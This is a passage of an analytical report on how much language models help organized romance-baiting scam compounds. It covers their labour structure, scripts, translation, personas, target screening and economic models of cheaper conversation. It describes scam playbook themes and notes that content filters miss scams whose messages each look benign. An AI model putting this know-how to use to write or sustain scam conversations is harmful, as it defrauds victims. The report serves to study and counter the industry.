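# How Much Language Models Help Organized Scam Operations

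## What organized scam operations are and what AI uplift means

Organized scam operations are criminal businesses that defraud people over the internet. Their staff work in shifts, follow scripts and write under false names. Many operations run from scam compounds, which are guarded sites, mostly in Southeast Asia, where criminal companies house workers they have often trafficked or trapped in debt. *A Wicked Problem* (2026), a report by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), cites an estimate of over $43.8 billion a year for the industry in the Mekong region alone.

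Most of the work in these operations is written conversation, often in a language the worker does not speak. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write, translate and sustain these conversations, and scam workers now use them daily. How much the operations gain is harder to say, because they were already big and profitable without them.

### One scam from first message to last payment

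Romance-baiting is the scam that matters most here. A stranger builds a romantic or friendly bond with the target online, then steers them into a fake investment. Many researchers now avoid the older name, pig butchering, as dehumanizing because it likens victims to hogs fattened for slaughter. *'Fake love' crypto scammers ensnare US victims* (Chopra and Goldhamer, 2024) describes a typical case, in which Shreya Datta, a 37-year-old technology professional in Philadelphia, lost $450,000 to a supposed wine trader who courted her online for months.

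Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 industry insiders for *Love, Lies, and Language Models* and describe how such a scam starts. Workers send bulk "wrong number" texts or open many conversations from dating profiles, and use the first exchanges to learn a target's age, job, city, family situation and investment experience. They drop people who have little money or rarely answer. They are looking for someone like Datta, who has a professional job and retirement savings.

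The worker then spends weeks or months building trust, writing every day as a persona, an invented person with photographs and a life story who is usually attractive and self-made. Datta's wine trader had a flirtatious smile and sent texts full of emojis, and the scammers backed him up with deepfake videos, footage digitally altered to show a false face. The worker brings up money gradually, as friendly advice from someone who happens to do well out of investing.

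Extraction is the last stage, and it is short. Once the target trusts the persona, the frontline worker hands the conversation to a senior operator, who brings the target onto a fraudulent investment platform. Early deposits appear to grow, and the operators often allow a small real withdrawal to make the platform look genuine. They then press for larger sums. When the target tries to cash out, the operators invent fees, frozen accounts or system errors to get more money. Datta lost her savings and retirement funds and ended up in debt; she said she felt as if her "brain was hacked". Gressel and colleagues call the three stages Hook, Line and Sinker, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls them ping, zing and sting.

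### Who owns the compounds and who works in them

A large compound resembles a company town. Survivors told OHCHR about sites of more than 500 acres with dormitories, supermarkets, restaurants and casinos, surrounded by walls topped with barbed wire and watched by armed guards. Different people often run the site and the scams. According to Gressel and colleagues, compound managers supply offices, food, lodging and protection from the local authorities to several "online investment companies" at once, and each company has divisions for particular scams. *Scam Compounds in Myanmar* (2026), a Myanmar Witness investigation based largely on satellite images and online footage, sorts the sites into five types, from fortified parks down to small enclosed offices and clearings under tree cover.

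The bosses are mostly Chinese and Taiwanese, at least in Cambodia (Le, 2026, *Cambodia's Scam Crackdown Has Failed to Stop the Industry's Global Spread*). They depend on local protectors. In Myanmar, these are militias, many of them allied with the ruling military. The U.S. Congress has accused politicians and business figures in Cambodia of providing money, buildings and connections (Associated Press, 2026, *Takeaways from AP's report on stranded workers after Cambodia's crackdown*).

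Many of the people typing the messages are victims themselves. Recruiters advertise well-paid office jobs abroad, and on arrival the workers lose their passports and learn what the job is. Their employers then charge them for food, lodging and invented extras so that their debt grows faster than their pay. One insider told Gressel and colleagues of a bill for "breathing seaside air". *UN report exposes torture, rape in Southeast Asia's multi-billion-dollar scam centres* (Mishra, 2026) includes the account of a Thai survivor who had to bring in $9,500 a day or face fines, beatings or sale to another compound. Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man trafficked to Myanmar, had four days to make each target fall in love with "Ella", a 28-year-old Singaporean. He told the Associated Press that he chatted with more than 100 people on a typical shift while supervisors walked the room with electric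 batons (*How global scammers in Myanmar use US tech to fleece people*, 2026).

Other workers come knowingly, but OHCHR holds that most of the workforce was deceived about the job or its conditions. It counts as trafficked anyone the syndicates deceived, threatened or coerced into the work. Under international law, a person's consent does not change that status once the recruiter has used such means. However, there is no representative sample of workers, and OHCHR interviewed 19 survivors. Le reports that voluntary applicants appear to fill a growing share of the posts advertised for Cambodia, some out of desperation and some for the pay.

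### How large the industry is

OHCHR puts the workforce at 300,000 or more, from 66 countries, based on sources from May 2024 and June 2025, before the largest raids. In August 2023, it estimated that there were at least 120,000 workers in Myanmar and around 100,000 in Cambodia, as UNOG Newsroom reported in *Hundreds of thousands trafficked into online criminality in southeast Asia*. In 2026, Hogan, Fankhauser and Fell still cited the Myanmar figure in *Scam centres growing 'exponentially' despite Myanmar crackdown*, and the Associated Press still cited the Cambodian one. After three years of construction, raids and mass releases, it seems best to read both national estimates as orders of magnitude.

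Counts of sites vary even more, mainly because people count different things. Gressel and colleagues identified over 500 suspected sites across Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines, using survivors' accounts, reports from aid groups and undercover contacts on Telegram. Myanmar Witness lists 102 suspected compounds in Myanmar. For Cambodia, the watchdog CyberScamMonitor has confirmed 182 locations and has evidence of roughly 300, while Amnesty International identified 86, according to AsiaOne's *Amnesty says Cambodia scam centres still operating despite crackdowns* (2026). The Cambodian government says it has raided 972, which presumably includes rented flats and hotel floors that no outside group would call a compound.

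### The raids of 2025 and 2026

In February 2025, some 7,000 people left compounds on the Thai-Myanmar border in just over two weeks, and Thailand cut electricity, fuel and internet connections to the area. The effect was brief. PBS reported in *Myanmar has declared a zero tolerance policy for cyberscams* that C4ADS, a nonprofit that analyses conflict data, looked at satellite images of 21 known compounds around the border town of Myawaddy and found that 14 had built or expanded since January 2025. Starlink satellite internet dishes soon covered many of the roofs, according to The Japan Times (2025).

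In October 2025 the Myanmar military raided KK Park, a compound that had held up to an estimated 25,000 workers, according to Hogan and colleagues. Victims told Myanmar Witness that the bosses had advance warning and moved operations to nearby compounds. By January 2026 the think tank ISP-Myanmar had mapped the new locations in surrounding villages (*Kyar Phyant Scam Continues Their Operations*, 2026).

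Others went further inland. The Associated Press reported in mid-2026 that operators had built at least 25 new compounds deep inside Myanmar since the autumn crackdown. The count comes from satellite images that the International Justice Mission, an anti-trafficking group, analysed and the news agency reviewed. The images cannot prove what people do inside the buildings, but for at least 13 of the sites there are also records of devices that scammers used to go online there between March and May. The raids continued on 27 November 2026, when troops entered three compounds in Myawaddy and detained more than 150 people, according to Karen News' *Myanmar Junta Raids Scam Compounds in Myawaddy* (2026).

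Cambodia began its own crackdown in July 2025 and stepped it up early in 2026, which put tens of thousands of former workers on the streets. It had deported 23,760 foreigners by October 2026, according to government figures in Xinhua's *972 sites raided, 23,760 foreigners deported in Cambodia's anti-scam operations* (2026). In June, Amnesty found that the authorities had intervened at only 24 of its 86 sites. The government declared in August that no compounds remained, but in late October Le still found what looked like romance-scam recruitment on a Telegram channel for jobs in Cambodia.

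The structure of the business has clearly changed. Le traces Cambodian operators to Vietnam, Sri Lanka, Timor-Leste, Nigeria and elsewhere, often in small teams. In October 2026, Vietnamese police charged 88 foreigners over romance scams they had run from a rented hotel with equipment and data from Cambodia. A newcomer can buy scripts, victim databases and money laundering services on Telegram, and the Vietnamese investigator Ngo Minh Hieu estimates that a 15-person operation costs less than $4,000 to start. A team that small cannot employ speakers of every target's language, so a chatbot may be more useful to it than to a compound with thousands of workers.

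### The AI terms

A large language model, or LLM, is an AI system trained on a vast amount of text to continue a piece of writing plausibly. Its developers train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Whoever sets it up can also give it instructions that apply to the whole conversation, such as to write as a 30-year-old woman in the beauty trade and keep every reply short.

How much a developer can see of its model's use depends on how people access the model. Most people use a chat website or app. Programmers can also use an API, which lets other software send requests to the company's model. A scam operation could use an API to build the model into its own messaging program. In both cases, the text passes through computers that the company or its partners control, and the company can cut off the account. With an open-weight model, however, the developer publishes the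 model's files, and anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't monitor it.

Refusals and content filters are two safeguards that come up repeatedly. In a refusal, the model declines a request it judges harmful, as it was trained to do. A content filter is a separate program that reads messages and marks each one as harmful or harmless. Both work best when the harm is visible in the text. Gressel and colleagues point out that safeguards work less well when each message looks benign and the bad intent emerges only over a long exchange. For example, a romance-baiting worker may send many people the ordinary question "Did you sleep well?"

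### Uplift

Uplift is the difference AI makes to what an operation achieves or spends, compared with the same operation using its next best tools. The operation without the LLM is called the counterfactual baseline. For a scam company, that means copy-and-paste scripts, older translation software and more workers. This is a strong baseline. OHCHR's estimates from August 2023, only nine months after ChatGPT's release, add up to about 220,000 workers in two countries, and chatbots cannot have contributed much to the growth of an industry that size.

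Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives a working definition of uplift in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without it, and assesses it by speed, scale and depth. The definition appears in a chapter on hacking. Applied to scams, speed would be how fast a worker can reply or a team can set up a new persona, scale would be how many targets the team can work on at once, and depth would be how far the team can get with each target.

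"Without AI" can mean without any language model or without one company's model. The first is the right baseline for asking how much the technology helps scammers. The second is the one that matters for judging what a single company achieves by refusing requests or closing accounts. Uplift could be large against the first baseline and close to zero against the second, because a scammer without access to one company's model would probably turn to a competitor's chatbot or an open-weight model.

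Reports on AI and fraud often conflate four measures that can change independently: how common AI use is among scam workers, how much labour it saves, how many more people the operation reaches, and how much more money victims lose.

An invented scam company has 100 frontline workers and ten senior operators. Each senior operator can extract money from four victims a month, at an average loss of $20,000, so the company takes $800,000 a month. The frontline already delivers more trusting targets than the seniors can handle. If every frontline worker gets a chatbot, writes each message in half the time and contacts twice as many people, the seniors still extract money from only 40 victims a month. Unless they use the longer queue to pick richer victims, losses stay at $800,000, even though the whole frontline uses AI every day. If instead only the ten seniors use the chatbot, and it helps each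 of them extract money from five victims a month, 9% of the staff use AI and losses rise by a quarter, to $1 million.

A flat total can also lead readers to underestimate uplift. If raids took away a third of a company's workers and chatbots let the rest keep up the company's old pace, victims would lose as much as before, but the uplift would be considerable because losses would have fallen without the chatbots.

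## Field research on scripts, translation and false identities

Scam companies ran long conversations in foreign languages well before chatbots could help them. *Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler et al., 2025) dates the emergence of romance-baiting in China to early 2016, almost seven years before the release of ChatGPT. To judge what a language model adds, we need to know how workers wrote, translated and kept up false identities without one. Researchers have pieced this together from former workers, victims, and manuals from raided compounds.

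### The interviews and their limits

The most detailed account of who does what inside a scam company comes from Gressel and colleagues, who interviewed 145 insiders and five victims between 2022 and 2025. The paper's appendix dates the insider interviews to 2022–2024, but the questions about AI ran into 2025, so the longer period is probably correct. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level workers, most of them trafficking survivors. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, smugglers, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers reached the insiders through aid groups, survivor networks and their own field contacts, and the victims through a Chinese peer-support group. They only interviewed people who were physically safe and mentally stable enough to take part.

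For the participants' safety, nobody recorded the conversations. The researchers took detailed notes, with interpreters where necessary, and later sorted the notes into themes. As a check, two of them coded the same subset of interviews separately and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.82. Kappa measures how far two coders agree beyond what luck would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

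If the two researchers coding the notes would have agreed on half the items by chance, a kappa of 0.82 means they agreed on 91%. That is a good score, but it only shows that they read the notes the same way. The notes could still be incomplete, and the people interviewed could be wrong about parts of the company they never saw.

The bigger problem is that the sample leans towards people who got out and then met an aid group. A random sample of 145 workers would be informative even for an industry of 300,000, but this one tends to miss workers who are still locked in and those who are doing well and don't want to leave. Amerhauser and Thill (2025), in *Compound Crime*, report that some people who arrived under false pretences stayed for the commissions. The sample's bias is probably tolerable for questions about how a company organizes its work, since coerced and willing workers see the same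 desks and team leaders. It is more serious for questions about how good the workers are at their jobs.

*Compound Crime* is a report for the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, a research organization. For the report, 14 researchers and local partners made field visits in Southeast Asia in the first half of 2024 and interviewed journalists, aid groups and people who had worked in scam centres and money laundering companies. A companion brief on money flows, *The Business of Exploitation* (Amerhauser and Thill, 2025), draws on research by a team of the same size in the same six months.

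A reviewer for The Diplomat (2025) considered the book *Scam* (2025), by Ivan Franceschini, Ling Li and Mark Bo, the most complete synthesis so far of how the industry emerged and spread. Franceschini and Li also co-wrote the paper by Gressel and colleagues, so where the book and the paper agree, they shouldn't count as two independent findings.

For *Hello, is this Anna?*, Oak and Shafiq (2025) interviewed 26 scam victims in depth. For *An Explorative Study of Pig Butchering Scams*, Acharya and Holz (2024) searched about 770,000 social media posts, but could confirm only 146 people describing their own experience of such a scam. They added 2,570 accounts from databases where victims report abuse and 50 case studies from the news. They looked for a long period of grooming when choosing which cases to count, so their collection can't show how often scammers skip it. Neither study is likely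 to include the many people whom scammers dropped after a few messages.

Complete chat logs are even rarer. Spokoyny and colleagues know of no collection of scam transcripts, public or private. They started their own by having a language model play the victim. They invented 37 people, gave them accounts on the social networks Truth Social and Bluesky, and waited for scammers to write first.

### Who does what in a division of 300

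Gressel and colleagues mapped one division of a company in Myanmar, with about 300 staff. Trafficking survivors drew floor plans of the offices, and human resources staff confirmed the headcounts. Contact and trust-building occupied 87% of the staff, about 260 people. The remaining 13%, about 40 people, handled extraction as well as strategy, money laundering and technical systems, so fewer than 40 must have talked victims into paying.

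This is the best available figure for how much of the work is conversation, but it comes from a single division, and the paper's abstract applies it to scam labour in general. Other operations are organized differently. One insider described a company of around 100 people in teams of 12, where newcomers joined a "customer attracting" team and sent scripted messages. Amerhauser and Thill mention thousands of smaller operations in apartments and other modest premises, where one person may well do several of these jobs. Still, if the true share across the industry were 70%, most scam workers would spend their shifts writing to targets.

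More importantly, Gressel and colleagues do not split the 87% between contact and trust-building. Contact is largely sending the same openers to many people, which does not require a language model, while trust-building requires replying to whatever the target writes. A division with 200 people on contact and 60 on trust-building would have much less use for a chatbot's conversational skill than one with those numbers reversed.

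### Scripts, training and quotas

Romance-baiting scams are similar across compounds, often because the companies use standardized manuals. Amerhauser and Thill report that such manuals have turned up in raided compounds and are easy to find online. The British defence think tank RUSI sees manuals with ready-made scripts as a sign of how professional the business has become (*Trafficking into Forced Criminality*).

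Gressel and colleagues analysed one playbook and found five main themes. Workers learn to open with compliments that fit the target's profile. They give small instructions that sound like concern, for example about meals and bedtime, which get the target used to following instructions. They share a tragic past to encourage the target to confide in them. They display wealth and expertise, often in passing. Finally, they describe a future together, down to the cars the couple will own. Other training material covers handling objections and keeping the persona consistent.

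Some scripts also set a timetable. Okindo, a former compound worker who targeted American estate agents, said his bosses had laid out a week-long scam day by day, including when to discuss properties and when to bring up cryptocurrency (Insurance Journal's *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’ at Asia Fraud* (2025)).

The one conversation that Spokoyny and colleagues describe from start to finish followed a similar order but more slowly. A self-described Ukrainian beautician greeted "Jason", the researchers' persona of a 53-year-old software engineer, on Truth Social. The two exchanged only about a dozen messages in the first five days before the scammer asked to move to another app. On WhatsApp, they messaged daily, with morning greetings, photographs, and talk of meals and exercise. The scammer then mentioned an article about bitcoin, offered to teach Jason how to invest,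 and on day 12 pushed him to install a fraudulent trading app.

The researchers chose this conversation as representative, but it is still one case. It also shows only what the target saw. The log would look much the same whether the scammer pasted the messages from a manual, wrote them freely or took them from a chatbot.

Nobody has published a measurement of what share of workers' messages are copied and pasted. One Malaysian survivor of a compound in Myawaddy told Gressel and colleagues that the company supplied dialogues and "we just had to copy and paste". But the same person also described extensive training in giving targets "emotional value" and in a popular personality test, which workers would not need if they only pasted. Most likely, openers are almost entirely standard text, and workers write more of their own as a target starts to ask questions and tell stories.

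A man inside the Boshang compound in the Golden Triangle sent hundreds of introductory messages by hand every night, according to the WIRED article quoted in Pixel Envy's *Secrets of a Scam Compound*. The man, who leaked the compound's internal documents to the WIRED reporter Andy Greenberg, had received little orientation beyond training in fake profiles and a set of scripts.

Amerhauser and Thill report that workers have to contact a certain number of targets a day or bring in a minimum sum each month. Companies that pay at all offer a base wage of roughly $300 to $700 a month, sometimes with a commission or a fixed share of the proceeds. These rules reward volume, so a worker who has to reach a fixed number of strangers in a 12-hour shift has a strong incentive to paste text rather than write each message.

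Scripts and training already let a scam company put inexperienced workers to work quickly, and reusing the text costs almost nothing. A language model adds little to an opening message that already works, but it is more useful when the target writes something the scripts do not cover.

### Crossing languages without a chatbot

Language was less of a problem for the early scam industry, because Chinese-speaking workers could defraud Chinese-speaking targets from any of its bases. According to The Diplomat's summary, *Scam* traces the industry from telephone fraud in Taiwan in the 1990s to mainland China and then, in the 2010s, to Southeast Asia. Language became a difficulty when companies began targeting people in North America, Europe and Australia.

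Some operations recruited people who already spoke their victims' language. Amerhauser and Thill observe that victims often live where the workers' languages are spoken, and that some staff work as translators. The industry's international workforce speaks many languages, although any single team may have only one or two. Some former workers said their bosses had told them not to target Asians, but scammers also often target people in Thailand, Vietnam, Singapore and Indonesia.

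Compounds in Cambodia have sold workers to each other for between $1,000 and $15,000, depending on the workers' skills and how short of labour the buyers were, according to Amerhauser and Thill. They do not say how much of the difference is due to languages. Fluent English probably raises the price, and if it does, the savings from using a chatbot include the premium for a bilingual worker.

The other solution was translation software. Many of the reports Amerhauser and Thill reviewed suggest that workers usually typed in their first or second language or used such software, rather than having AI generate the conversation. Their fieldwork ended in mid-2024, and they were unsure how widely scam operations used AI. Gressel and colleagues began asking insiders about AI use only months later, and all 34 said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. The difference could come partly from whom the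 two teams spoke to and what they asked. But a rapid change in late 2024 seems plausible, because a worker who already pastes text into a translation program can switch to a chatbot in an afternoon.

One worker who spoke no English told Gressel and colleagues that ChatGPT was much better than Google Translate because it could write in different emotional tones. Google Translate was apparently good enough for someone with no English to hold the job, but it was worse at sounding warm, playful or hurt at the right moment, which matters more in a courtship than in most written exchanges.

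Language skills also do not give a worker local knowledge. Okindo posed as a cattle rancher from Texas and as a soybean producer from Alabama, and his targets asked about housing markets in specific American towns. "If you miss any point, the realtor will know that you are a scam," he said in the Insurance Journal report. Before chatbots, a worker in this position could search the web, ask a colleague or change the subject, but these options took time or looked evasive.

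None of this research measures how many targets scammers lost because of bad translations, and the gain from better translation depends on that number. If clumsy English rarely put off the people who would eventually have paid, fluent English mostly makes scammers' work easier. If it put off half of them, language models could have doubled the number who stay in the conversation.

### Building a persona and sharing it

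The Malaysian survivor said that the boss bought phone numbers and identity documents in bulk from data brokers, and workers used them to register social media profiles. According to Gressel and colleagues, a set of identity documents for one profile costs $70 to $100. Amerhauser and Thill found that vendors on Telegram also sell packages of photographs for fake profiles. Some operations use SIM boxes, devices that send thousands of texts at once from numbers that look local.

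Scammers have to be able to answer questions about their false biographies. A survivor from Myawaddy played a successful woman in her thirties who worked in the beauty industry. The company had picked this trade because most men would not ask about the details, and because it made the character look financially independent (Gressel and colleagues). The scammer who wrote to "Jason" also claimed to be a beautician. This may be a coincidence, but it would also be consistent with companies copying each other's manuals.

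Scammers' accounts on dating sites and social networks do not last, so workers try to move conversations off them early. In about a third of the conversations that Spokoyny and colleagues logged, the scammer tried to switch to an encrypted messaging app, where the original platform can no longer see the messages. A Chinese survivor from Sihanoukville told Gressel and colleagues that workers also persuaded targets to delete their dating apps. The workers presented this as proof of commitment, but the real reason was that their own profiles on those apps were about to change.

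Several people can operate the same persona. One worker's all-male team posed as soldiers and made video calls from a shared laptop with face-swapping software, which let the whole team use one soldier's face with many targets. A Vietnamese worker used similar software to pass as Chinese or Japanese. Companies without face-swapping software could have a stand-in appear briefly on camera, and video calls were rare in any case. Gressel and colleagues also heard of a "materials team" that produced pictures on demand, such as a beach photograph for a persona who had just mentioned a holiday. Some of these pictures were AI-generated.

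Face-swapping and image-generation tools are AI but not language models. A report that a compound "uses AI" for its personas may refer only to these tools, which would be just as useful to a worker who wrote every message without help.

Written records probably help workers keep a shared persona consistent. Former workers told the *Compound Crime* researchers that they typically stayed several months at one site before the operators moved or sold them. A courtship can last that long, so a new worker sometimes has to take over the persona partway through. The replacement needs to know what "Ella" has said about her mother, and what the target has said about his divorce. This is all in the chat history, but reading it takes a while. Language models are good at summarizing long conversations, so they could save time here too, although none of the field researchers report that companies used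 them for this.

### How workers screen targets

Trust-building takes weeks of labour, so companies try to reserve it for people who will pay. In the Malaysian survivor's company, the team decided from the first few conversations whether to continue, and workers labelled the target accordingly. According to Gressel and colleagues, companies look for money and for signs that a person is open to manipulation, such as loneliness and a lack of scepticism. Workers also drop people who keep expressing doubts or with whom they fail to build rapport, and the sorting continues into early trust-building.

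Amerhauser and Thill found that workers often pose as women to attract middle-aged and older men, while other operations specialise in targeting women, elderly people or LGBTQI+ people. Many look for people who have recently divorced or lost a family member. But victims also include experienced investors and the chief executive of an American bank, so these preferences are a poor guide to who is safe.

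The opening message helps select targets. Most people ignore a text meant for a stranger, and Spokoyny and colleagues suggest that those who reply are likely to be more vulnerable than average. Their own conversation also shows how patient a scammer can be with a target who looks promising. Jason claimed to own only a little over $300 in bitcoin, but he was a software engineer in his fifties. The scammer kept writing until the researchers ended the exchange on day 28, more than two weeks after Jason first failed to install the app.

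Scam companies screen targets because their workers have limited time. If a tool reduced the time each conversation took, a company could keep talking to people it now drops, though these are the less profitable targets, which is why it drops them.

### Why senior staff take the money

When a senior operator takes over a conversation, they also take over the account. "My manager took over the account," one insider told Gressel and colleagues. Another said that the account went to a different team once the relationship was fairly stable, and that they did not know how that team got the money. The target therefore sees the same name, photograph and chat history as before and has no obvious way to notice the change, which limits what researchers can learn about it from interviewing victims.

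The evidence that senior specialists handle extraction is strong, at least in the larger companies. According to the paper's main text, all 145 insiders emphasized this, while according to the appendix, 127 reported systematic handovers. Even the lower number is 88% of the sample, and it includes people from different compounds and countries.

Insiders said the rule exists mainly because one clumsy message can waste weeks of grooming. The operator has to improvise, sense how the target feels and answer resistance as it comes up. One victim had refused to invest for a long time. The scammer praised this caution, apologized for any discomfort and suggested that the victim help manage the scammer's own account instead. Talk of a shared future and larger sums began only after that. The senior operator also has to coordinate with whoever runs the fake platform, invents the transactions and launders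 the payments. The platform itself is easy to get, since a copy of an investment site with its source code sells for a little over $200.

Companies may have another reason for the handover, which the insiders did not mention. Many frontline workers are captives with debts to their employer, and a captive who controlled the payment details could divert the money or warn the target. Companies would therefore have reason to keep extraction among trusted staff even if every frontline worker were very persuasive. If this is part of their reasoning, better writing tools on the frontline would not lead them to give up the handover.

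Small teams may not be able to divide the work this way. When a handful of scammers work from a rented flat, the person who courts the target may also take the money. If a chatbot saved this person two hours of small talk a day, they could spend those hours getting money out of targets. A frontline worker in a large compound could not use the time this way, because other workers do that job.

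## The economics of cheaper conversation

A scam company's revenue is the product of five numbers:

revenue = contacts × reply rate × share reaching trust × share paying × average loss

Suppose a hypothetical scam company messages 100,000 people. If 2% reply, 5% of those come to trust the persona, 20% of those pay, and each payer loses $20,000, then 20 people pay and the company takes $400,000. A 10% rise in any one factor raises revenue by 10% if the others stay the same, but often they don't. For example, a friendlier opening message may attract many extra replies from people who will never pay.

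| Factor | What a language model could do | What else limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts | Write openers in more languages and vary the wording | Phone numbers, accounts, identity documents |
| Reply rate | Fit the opener to the target's profile | Most people ignore strangers |
| Share reaching trust | Translate, set the right tone, reply quickly | The target's doubts, friends and family |
| Share paying | Help senior operators answer objections | Senior operators' time |
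| Average loss | Help workers find and keep richer targets | What the target owns or can borrow |

The third factor seems the most promising for scammers, since trust-building is mostly conversation. It is also close to what experiments measure when they compare how often people comply with requests from models and from humans. Scammers probably have less to gain from the first factor, because opening messages are already nearly free and a chatbot does not make phone numbers or identity documents cheaper.

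Labour is not in the formula because it is a cost. If a chatbot lets one worker do the job of two and nothing else changes, revenue stays the same and profit rises.

### Why an implausible opening can pay

Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, asked why advance-fee scammers, who promise a fortune in return for a small payment, kept using a story that most people recognized. On one website that collects scam emails, 51% of the advance-fee emails mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned a different West African country, though the scammers could just as easily have named a country elsewhere.

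Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued that the absurdity of scam emails saves labour. Sending an email is nearly free, but every reply starts a correspondence that someone has to keep up. The scammer does worst when a person writes back for two weeks and then recognizes the scam. A ridiculous story puts most of these people off at the start. A more sensible email would bring in more replies, including more from people who would eventually pay, but the scammer would spend so much time on the rest that profit would fall.

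The argument rests on a simple rule. Let P be the chance that a target pays, G the scammer's net gain if they do, and C the cost of the conversation. The expected return from starting the conversation is:

P × G − (1 − P) × C

This is positive when P is greater than C / (G + C). Since G is what remains after paying for the conversation, G + C is the whole amount the target hands over. A target is therefore worth pursuing when:

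chance of payment > conversation cost / amount gained

If a successful scam brings in $5,000 and each conversation costs $50, the scammer breaks even when a target has a 1% chance of paying. If a chatbot cuts the cost to $5, the break-even chance drops to 0.1%. Of 1,000 people who each have a 0.5% chance of paying, five pay on average, which brings in $25,000. The scammer loses $25,000 if each conversation costs $50, because the total cost is $50,000, but makes $20,000 if each costs $5.

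The number of extra victims from cheaper conversation depends on how well scammers can tell good prospects from bad ones. In one of Herley's examples, 1% of people would pay if approached, the gain is nine times the cost, and the scammer can pick the likelier payer out of a random pair 90% of the time. The most profitable strategy is then to pursue 34% of the people who would pay and 1.3% of everyone else. If only the cost changes, falling to a tenth, the same method gives about 80% and 17%. Total spending stays roughly the same and the number of victims more than doubles. The number of conversations rises about elevenfold, and nearly all the extra ones are with people who never pay.

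Cheaper conversation also makes a small scam business less risky. Herley describes a scammer with $10,000 who spends $20 on each target and has a one in 1,000 chance of success each time. This scammer has a 60% chance of going broke before finding a victim. At $2 a target, the same money buys 5,000 attempts, and the chance that all of them fail is under 1%. The lower risk matters little to a compound with hundreds of workers, but it could decide whether a small new team survives.

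Herley had no data on what scammers spend or earn, and the emails could have a more ordinary explanation, such as scammers copying letters that had worked for others. The break-even rule does not depend on which explanation is right. It also fits romance-baiting, where the opener is an ordinary wrong-number text and most of the sorting happens later. At each point, the worker or team leader has to decide whether the chance of payment justifies the remaining cost of the conversation. Money already spent on the target is irrelevant. If the remaining weeks of chat become cheaper, companies should drop fewer targets, and do so later.

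### Replies to Herley

Some scammers had moved away from implausible stories before language models could help them. *How Vulnerable Are We To Scams* (2015) responds to Herley by pointing out that advance-fee scams were becoming more targeted, which made them believable to more people and raised their yield. Better targeting is another way to waste less labour, because it makes payment more likely rather than conversation cheaper.

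Schneier and Raghavan (2023), in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, applied Herley's reasoning to chatbots a few months after ChatGPT came out. They argued that the labour of persuading people, rather than the number of initial replies, limited scams, and that language models were about to remove this limit. One scammer with a laptop could then run hundreds or thousands of conversations at once, and could use subtler stories that more people would fall for, because talking to doubters would no longer take much labour.

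The reasoning behind this forecast is sound for a scammer who works alone, but weaker for a company that already has hundreds of people to persuade victims and may be short of something other than labor.

*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) uses a toy model in which the value of a cyberattack is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of developing the attack. High development costs explain why attackers rarely target software with few users. The same probably holds for languages. A manual in Danish and a team of Danish speakers cost about as much whether a scam company finds ten victims or 1,000, so small countries have had some protection. Machine translation had already weakened that protection, and chatbots should weaken it further.

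Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, found that researching a person and writing them a tailored first email took about 34 minutes by hand, while their AI tool did it for about four cents. They also estimated hourly profit, assuming that each successful scam brings in $136 and that a click leads to payment 2.35% of the time. For a scammer who could otherwise earn an average Russian wage, expert work by hand lost $2 an hour, while full automation made almost $95 an hour.

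The gap is large, but the $95 figure is only as reliable as its inputs. The 2.35% comes from legitimate marketing, and Heiding and colleagues left out the time it takes to turn a click into money, so they expect their profit figures to be too high. In romance-baiting, that step takes weeks of conversation and most of the labour. Their estimate therefore applies mainly to the contact stage.

Scammers also face people who waste their time on purpose. Herley suggested adding plausible targets who never pay, so that scammers must search harder for real ones. In *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting*, Satyam, Siadati and colleagues (2026) modelled a version in which chatbots pose as victims and try to get the scammer to reveal mule accounts, the bank accounts through which scammers move stolen money. The scammer in the model watches for suspicious replies and decides each turn whether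 to continue.

Cutting the scammer's cost per turn to an eighth had the effect Herley's rule predicts. The share of conversations the scammer abandoned fell from 14% to zero, and the average payoff per conversation rose from 29.3 to 40.1 in the model's units. But the scammer also became less careful. The share of decoy conversations that exposed a mule account rose from 22% to 32%.

Contacting people eight times as fast helped the scammer much less. The payoff per conversation hardly changed, and the scammer used up all 50 mule accounts in 0.08 days instead of 0.68. Satyam and colleagues partly built this result into the model by not letting the scammer replace lost accounts. They also assumed that 30% of contacts were decoys, presumably far more than any real scammer meets, and the scam became unprofitable only when decoys reached 55–60%. Still, the simulation illustrates how a scammer can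 run out of mule accounts before running out of people to contact.

### When the front line is not the bottleneck

Chatbots on the front line raise losses only as far as the senior operators can keep up:

handovers used = the smaller of (handovers supplied, handovers senior staff can take)

The figures in this example are illustrative, and no company has published real ones. A company's front line supplies 15 handovers a week, and its senior staff can take 20. If chatbots double the front line's output to 30, the senior staff can still take only 20. Completed scams then rise by only a third, assuming the same share of handovers ends in payment.

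The company could instead use the chatbots to cut staff. In the Myanmar division that Gressel and colleagues mapped, front-line workers made up 87% of staff. If half of them can supply the same 15 handovers, total headcount falls by 43.5%, or about 130 people in a division of 300, and victims lose as much as before. The company could also keep two thirds of the front line, enough to supply the 20 handovers that the seniors can take. Headcount would then fall by 29%, and completed scams would rise by a third.

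AI could save scam operations a great deal of labour without raising victims' losses in proportion. With the same software, an operation that keeps all its front-line staff takes more money from victims than before, but one that cuts half of them does not.

The limit on how many targets senior staff can handle is temporary. A company with a queue of trusting targets has a strong incentive to promote good frontline workers, give senior staff their own chatbots, or let them pick the richest 20 of the 30 targets. Gressel and colleagues expect human specialists to keep handling extraction, but a company can train more of them. The bottleneck therefore seems to matter most over months and less over several years.

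Even when conversation is cheaper, a scam company may run into other limits. Herley notes that criminals can steal bank passwords by the million but still have to recruit and manage money mules to empty the accounts. Scam companies also compete for the same victims. A company that doubles its contacts alone can expect close to twice the replies, but if every company does so, people will receive twice as many wrong-number texts and may stop answering them. Adding up the gains each company could make alone would therefore overstate the gain to the industry.

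### Does a captive worker cost less than a model?

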